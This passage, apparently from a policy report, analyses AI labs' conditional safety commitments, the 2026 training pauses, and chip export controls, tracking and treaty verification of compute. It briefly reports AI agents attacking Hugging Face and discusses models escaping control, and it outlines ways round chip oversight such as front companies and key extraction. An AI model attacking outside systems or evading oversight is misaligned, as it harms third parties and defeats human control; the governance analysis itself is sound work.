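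The contest seems closer to AI in this respect, because a trailing company's model can also escape or help a terrorist. But in the contest, every newcomer is identical to the existing players. If they differ, each newcomer might care least about safety, as in Varian's weakest-link case.

In this contest, any level of risk above the stopping point is also stable. If everyone is taking a 50% risk, a player that becomes more careful gives up part of its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. AI companies have put similar reasoning into their safety policies.

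### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic again promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

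The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. A footnote in later versions said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Outside these exceptions, the promise didn't depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" is what matters to society. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing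 development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer be able to stop theft by the most capable states, but it promises only to pursue ambitious research projects towards that level of security itself.

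An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds commitments that depend on competitors. The table lists them as of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
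| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

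The promise for when Anthropic leads is much like the leader's rule in the race model, in that precautions last only as long as the lead. None of the three promises covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic promises no delay in such a race, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

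Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and acknowledges it will often lack the information to be sure. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic specified that progress must actually be twice as fast as before, so AI tools that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count.

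This detail mattered within months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, a Reuters report, says METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the threshold, but the comparison seems to be with progress made without AI's help, which by itself doesn't meet Anthropic's definition. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of the policy that month, shortly before its shares went on sale.

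Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change. He had argued earlier that a developer should be free to drop its commitments if someone who didn't share them was close to building more capable models. A promise with that condition is easier to keep, and it doesn't require a careful company to become irrelevant. One critic accepted that Karnofsky had been open about this, but recalled that other Anthropic employees had never presented the policy as depending on what competitors did. If so, the loss of trust may matter more than the policy's wording, because rivals and governments have less reason to rely on the company's next promise.

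In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects most strongly to the lack of any condition that a model must meet before release. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve its regular risk reports. These rules make a dangerous decision more visible and probably somewhat harder to take, but they don't prevent it.

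### When a rival's carelessness becomes an excuse

Other companies' policies had conditional clauses before Anthropic rewrote its own. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on how protective the least careful developer is. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

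These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model, a second source may add nothing. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, also from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepts marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but warns against using competitors' models as the baseline. Lowering safeguards leaves the total risk unchanged only if several conditions hold:

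- The company has judged the competitor's model correctly. Outsiders find it hard to measure what the model can do, or to be confident that its safeguards really are weaker.
- The danger doesn't grow with the number of users. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, probably do grow with it, so the same weakness in a second popular product causes more of them.
- Other companies don't respond by lowering their own safeguards. A single defector could lead many to do so at once, or they could do it in steps too small for anyone to notice.

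Even for misuse, two models are rarely perfect substitutes. An attacker who gets stuck with one can try the other, and a product that millions of people already use is easier to abuse than an obscure one that needs its own hardware.

For loss of control, the excuse is usually weaker still, because each unsafe system adds its own chance of escaping. In the example of ten developers, the total risk was 13% when eight were careful. If one of the eight became as careless as the other two, the total would rise to 17%, and that company could call the extra four points marginal. If all eight reasoned this way, the total would return to 40%. The excuse holds only if the systems have such similar flaws that they all fail together.

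Anthropic has put some limits on its use of the argument. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Governments would then at least know that the total was too high, which a company could hide by reporting only its own contribution.

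### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

Competitors kept releasing models. DeepSeek published an experimental one on 21 August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later, so its pause did not put it far behind. In late September OpenAI stopped most work on its most capable models after another incident, then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

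Nobody seems to have stopped because OpenAI did. This doesn't show that anyone sped up either, because companies prepare such releases for months.

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, a phrase he shares with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. The recent speed-up in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

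1. Each leading company takes in outside evaluators, who check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support to be legal.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that "we will do the same", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one company's restraint can spread, and the White House accord later that month called for similar steps. But Altman was copying a commitment to openness, and a developer loses much less ground by being open than by slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg,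 the head of Meta, suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back further. The Straits Times reports that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and would wait longer if its security and safety work wasn't good enough by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails.

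The policy's published promises don't clearly require such a delay, so a company can do more than it has committed to. But a company may also do less than it thinks necessary when it acts alone. Amodei recommended that every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it said it might lengthen over time. If each generation took four months and all improvement work stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. The current difference between 14 days and 60 roughly shows how much less a careful company will do alone than it wants everyone to do.

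A company can also hold back in one area while rushing ahead in another. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, lists criticisms from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with examples of costly restraint, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, since a six-week delay may slow the race very little if it lets a company prepare a larger training run.

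The race model would explain much of this. American companies may feel little enmity towards one another on safety, so they can copy each other's evaluators. They fear a Chinese victory more, and Amodei says he rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But a simpler explanation also fits these events, which is that companies stop when their own systems frighten them and resume when they feel ready, whatever their rivals do.

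We can't tell from the events of 2026 which of these explanations is right. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed every company, so a rival that became more careful may have been reacting to the attack rather than to OpenAI's pause. The companies also chose when to stop and for how long, presumably when stopping would do them little harm. Anthropic was selling its shares to the public that autumn, which gave it reasons both to look responsible and to keep growing. Political pressure was changing too. And the pauses lasted weeks, while a rival that used one to train a larger model might need months to show any result.

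Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Evaluators with access to several of them could record how much computing power each used for safety and for new capabilities before a competitor's pause, and whether managers changed those plans afterwards. Anthropic's delay offers a chance to do this, because its competitors knew by 30 November that Anthropic's next training run would not start before January. If they started their own runs earlier than planned, that would support the fear that one developer's restraint encourages others to rush. If several adopted waiting periods that were not prompted by a law or a new incident, Amodei's hope that others will follow would look much more plausible.

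## Controlling who gets the computing power

Developers that ignore other companies' restraint still need chips, and somebody can refuse to sell them. Most plans for restraining unwilling developers therefore concentrate on compute. Sastry and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it has four properties that data, algorithms and trained models lack:

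- **Detectability.** Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity.
- **Excludability.** A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep it from others. Anyone who has a copy of an algorithm can pass it on and still have it.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations a second each one performs. Nobody can measure a research team's talent so exactly.
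- **A concentrated supply chain.** A few companies make the best chips and the machines and materials that go into them.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Some dangerous tools may also need very little compute. A single chip running at the speed assumed in the first section, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do AlphaFold's 10²⁰ FLOP of training in about three days. Controls on large purchases would not stop somebody from building a tool of that size.

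### From lithography machines to data centres

An AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A chip factory, usually owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, uses these and other machines to make chips designed by Nvidia or another firm. A packaging company then mounts each chip beside high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip working. Server makers build the chips into computers, which data-centre operators install by the thousand and often rent out.

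| Stage | Who does it | What a government can control | How a buyer might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron and a few others | Sales and servicing | Stockpiling machines, or learning to build them |
| High-bandwidth memory | A handful of suppliers | Sales | Stockpiling, or making it at home |
| Making and packaging chips | Mostly TSMC, for advanced chips | Whose designs a factory may make | Ordering through a front company |
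| Finished chips and servers | Nvidia, other designers and many resellers | Exports to a country or company | Smuggling through a third country |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | Who may rent the chips | Renting abroad or through an intermediary |

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90% in 2023 (*The Architecture of AI Leadership*). That share is unlikely to change quickly because, as Barnett notes, new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

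Controls on chipmaking machines involve the fewest companies but take effect slowly, because factories keep using the machines they already have. Controls on finished chips affect a developer's next purchase but have to cover many more sellers. The United States uses both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The same rule brought high-bandwidth memory under control, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

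Even a cooperative factory can be fooled about its customers. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to this kind of problem by requiring factories and packaging companies to make extra checks. They must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip until they can show otherwise, unless BIS recognises the designer.

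### How many chips a project needs

The number of chips in a training run is the total FLOP divided by what one chip does in the time available. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The table also lists the cost, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, and the power use, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

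| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Cost of the chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | $9 million | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | $90,000 | 4 kilowatts |

The largest projects are hard to hide because they have to buy nearly a billion dollars' worth of chips from a few suppliers and find enough power for a town. But 290 chips fit in 37 servers, in a large room that uses about as much electricity as a big office building. Satellite pictures wouldn't reveal it. The MIRI treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so its inspectors would have to worry about rooms like this one.

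A developer could also split a large training run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and six such sites would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. Partly for this reason, it recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Tracking will become less effective as better methods reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous training.

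### Export licences

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers have to apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can grant, grant with conditions or refuse. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by late 2026 sellers needed licences to ship the chips to about 40 countries. They also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going.

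The government decides how strict licensing is. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. This made it easier to license exports of Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. A Chinese developer with 29,000 licensed H200s could do the largest run in the table without any smuggled chips.

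China's own policy also limited sales. In April, Lohn (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that the Chinese government was apparently promoting domestic chips even if this meant near-term shortages. It may also fear depending on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*) reports that Nvidia has now stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Congress may soon make the limits harder to relax. The AI Overwatch Act, which its supporters hope to pass in December, would block for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200.

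A licence also gives the government little information about what happens after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip, notice when it goes to a third country, and stop restricted companies from renting the same computing power. The controls themselves do not give officials these abilities.

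### Smuggling and the tracking of sales

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through companies in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that over $300 million worth of servers went to China by a similar route, with false paperwork about the buyers. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes using mobile networks to authorise chips, describes both cases and cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached forbidden destinations in the three months to July 2025.

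A billion dollars buys about 32,000 H100s at $31,000 each, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP if one developer collected them all. This is an upper limit on what one buyer could have done, because smugglers probably charge more than the normal price and the chips probably went to many buyers. The estimate still helps explain why experts disagree about how serious smuggling is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says most assessments find diversion to be relatively small. A billion dollars is small compared with Nvidia's sales, but it is large compared with the needs of one training run. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the diversion of chips to China "indisputable" but its volume unknown.

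Prosecution also comes late. The shipments in the Los Angeles case allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. A chip that arrived at the start could have been used in ten 100-day training runs before anyone faced charges. In both cases, investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records because the chips did not report their location.

A registry would make the search quicker. It would record each chip's serial number, who bought it and where it should be, and sellers would update it after every resale. Phone networks already do something similar when they block handsets reported stolen. Inspectors could then visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Malaysia has taken a step in this direction. Its trade minister said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's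 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

New chips are much easier to register than old ones. Officials can record new chips at the few factories that make them, but smuggled chips may not appear in any formal record. Barnett adds that governments may keep chips in secret military sites and refuse to let anyone count them.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer that can rent chips doesn't need to smuggle them. As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres there could apparently sell computing time to Chinese companies lawfully. In October 2023, BIS had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. BIS had also advised companies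 that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

In November 2026 it changed course. BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, so that companies could not get round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the main parts:

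- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. This applies anywhere in the world.
- Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit.
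- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.
- Sellers need a licence for almost all shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the seller reports the sale.

The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a fortieth of the largest run in the table. They could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in just under four months. They could also run about 90 copies of the illustrative model from the first section. So the rule makes it much harder to rent enough chips for a leading model, but someone could still rent enough to train a smaller one or use a dangerous one that already exists.

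Enforcement depends on data centres checking their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects sellers to keep records of how a data centre finds out who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the seller can't claim ignorance. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm Katten, says the rule also covers a customer that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. Otherwise, the company could rent computing power through a subsidiary or a contractor.

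A patient buyer might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many providers. The rule would count the sites together if they were linked, but each provider may see only its own part of the work. Front companies that deceived a chip factory could presumably deceive a cloud provider too. But providers can share information, and a customer that wants 29,000 chips has to approach many of them, so large projects are much more likely to be discovered than small ones.

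BIS may also lack the legal power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists the bill among several that lawmakers were considering in December. BIS now claims in the rule that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. That claim will surprise providers who relied on the earlier advice, and a court might disagree with it.

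Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed restrictions on exporting the weights of some advanced models. The government had already announced that it would not enforce those restrictions. Limits on chips are a poor substitute for restrictions on weights, because someone with a copy of the weights may need only eight chips to run the model.

### Checking where a chip is

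Location verification would let officials check where a chip is without visiting it. In the most promising version, a trusted computer called a landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is no further away than

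300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km.

Signals in glass fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so in 10 milliseconds a signal can reach a chip at most 1,000 km away and return. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,000 km away, so an answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in mainland China.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. GPS is much easier to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and the real signals often don't reach chips inside a data centre.

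The method is less precise near a border. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a chip in Seoul would have to reply to a landmark in Seoul within 4 milliseconds to prove that it isn't in Qingdao. Legitimate chips may miss such deadlines because internet traffic takes detours. A message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km in a straight line, can travel over 11,000 km. Officials could allow more time by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. More legitimate chips could then pass, but a cheat with a fast radio link might pass too. Nobody can beat the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS thinks that if officials used that limit, more than half of the checks on legitimate chips might fail.

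A more serious attack is to extract a chip's secret key, so that another device near the landmark could answer for it when the chip is really in China. This is hard to do for thousands of chips, but a state might manage it. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Inspectors then wouldn't know where it went, but they would know which buyer to visit.

For these reasons CSET recommends combining the checks with physical inspections. It expects the checks to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but not trivial cost. It also argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS had estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Both could be right, because a system meant to withstand a determined state needs more landmarks and better security than a basic one, as well as people to follow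 up the leads.

Location doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it. This is a good reason to check cloud customers too, but not a reason to stop looking for smuggled chips.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for showing whether somebody has diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be timed replies or periodic inspections. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because an owner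 who knows the date can move the evidence.

Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its chip-tracking software. Tracking is now hard to dismiss as impossible, though software that works with a cooperative customer may not work against a smuggler.

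Some opponents fear that the bill would put a remote off switch in every chip. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids this, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring such a switch. Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill had not yet become law.

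### Rival factories, old chips and national advantage

Critics say that export controls push China to build its own supply chain, which would end American influence over it. Huawei's 2023 phone strengthened this worry because its Chinese-made chip was more advanced than many people had expected. China's policy of buying domestic chips despite shortages suggests that it is now willing to give up a lot for independence. Supporters of controls reply that China was pursuing independence long before October 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated in 2025 that a fully domestic supply chain was still years, if not decades, away.

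Both sides can be right, because controls may speed up China's chip industry and still leave it short of chips for years. In that case, the controls provide temporary influence that weakens as Chinese factories improve. Controls on chipmaking machines could make that influence last longer. Another pending bill, the Match Act, would press American allies to restrict more sales of these machines and would require American permission to service restricted machines already in use. But ASML still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and China can retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and China has previously restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need.

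Controls on new sales also don't cover the chips that people already own. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring a foreign data centre to get permission before it starts using old chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit. But the rule can't control chips already smuggled into China.

Old chips are a small problem for anyone trying to keep rivals away from the frontier, but a large one for anyone trying to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models was doubling every six months. If that continues, the largest runs will need 16 times as much in two years, and an owner of 29,000 old chips will fall far behind the leaders. But if methods improve tenfold a year, two years from now the same chips will do in one day what takes them 100 days today.

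Another complaint is that the controls serve American power more than safety. BIS describes its purpose as protecting national security and promoting American "strategic technology leadership". Whether a company needs a licence depends mostly on where it is headquartered and where the chips are going. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford for use at home even if it takes no safety precautions, while a Chinese company faces the same restrictions however good its precautions are.

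The controls can still help with safety in two ways. They may lengthen the lead that Amodei wants democracies to use for slowing down, though this helps only if those in the lead do slow down. They also concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that fewer governments would then have to take part in a treaty. However, China may trust such a treaty less if it sees safety as an excuse for holding it back. Such distrust has not ended cooperation so far. Three days after BIS filed its rule, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese account, promised to work together more on AI.

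Governments could use the same supply chain more directly for safety by making large chip sales depend on a developer's precautions, whatever its nationality. Buyers could make false promises to get the chips, so officials would need a way to check how buyers used them.

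## Checking what the computing power is used for

A government that sells chips on conditions, or signs a treaty with a rival, needs to know what the chips are used for. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers' self-reports don't replace outside oversight. Rivals may not sign a treaty without such checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

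Secrecy makes it hard to check what a data centre's chips are used for. Outsiders can count the chips without learning whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors with full access would find out, but they could also copy the model's weights. The developer therefore has to prove how it is using the chips while keeping the details of its work secret.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), inspectors have to account for what happens in the data centres they know about and make sure that nobody has large hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will use whichever type of site is less likely to get it caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 40% at hidden ones, the state will build a hidden site and have a 60% chance of getting away with it, however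 good the checks are at known sites.

### Known sites, step by step

Most plans for known sites build on a scheme that Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). The scheme relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a computer calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, almost any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore commit itself to a record by handing over the hash, without showing the record.

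1. The developer declares its chips and what it uses them for.
2. For each training run, it keeps a record of the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. It gives inspectors hashes of these records.
3. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
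5. For every hash from a chip, the developer must produce the training record that explains it. A trusted checker repeats selected stretches of the training and sees whether they lead to nearly the same weights.
6. If the record is genuine, it shows how much compute the run used and what data went into it, so inspectors can tell whether the run broke a rule.

Sampling works because a large training run leaves evidence on many chips. If a forbidden run used a share q of a country's chips, the chance that none of k randomly chosen chips were used in it is roughly (1 − q)ᵏ. In a country with a million AI chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might use 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, for 100 days. Inspecting 80 chips would then give a 90% chance of finding at least one that was used. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 290 chips in the same time, so inspectors would have to examine about 7,900 for the same chance of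 catching it. For a run on three chips, they would have to examine more than half the chips in the country.

Shavit estimated that catching any training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month, in a world with 10 million AI chips, would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips. If they were all as fast as Shavit assumed, the job would take roughly twice as many inspectors as he estimated, which would still be a small organisation by government standards.

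The fifth step is harder. Neither side will send its secrets to the other's computers, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a data centre that both sides trust and guard, where the checker repeats part of the work. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 290 chips for 100 days. The repeat also won't exactly match the original, because large training runs aren't perfectly reproducible. Researchers haven't settled how the checker can reliably allow for small differences without accepting a false record.

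Cryptography may eventually offer another way to check how computing power is used. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes methods by which one party runs agreed code on private data and proves that the result is correct, while the other party sees only the result. In 2023 Shavit found such methods far too slow for training the largest models.

Inspectors then have to add up all the work the chips did, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The data centre's operator keeps a register of its work, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A site able to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days could reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with 1% of its capacity, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of what the chips could have done,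 including time lost to faults and waiting. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave them a margin of 10%.

### Telling training from inference

Much of a data centre's work is inference, which the MIRI treaty would allow on existing models. Inspectors therefore need a way to check that chips supposedly serving customers aren't training anything.

One method is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, because only chips in training have to keep sharing corrections to the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links outside it. For the illustrative model with 400 billion weights, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 800 gigabytes. A link that carries 100 megabytes a second would take over two hours to send one set, and 100,000 such exchanges would take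 25 years. The same link could carry about 20,000 answers of 5 kilobytes each every second.

This is appealing because inspectors can check cables without seeing any code, but the limit doesn't stop training inside a group. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives inspectors time to notice. The same chips would need only about 23 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the treaty's limit for further training of an existing model.

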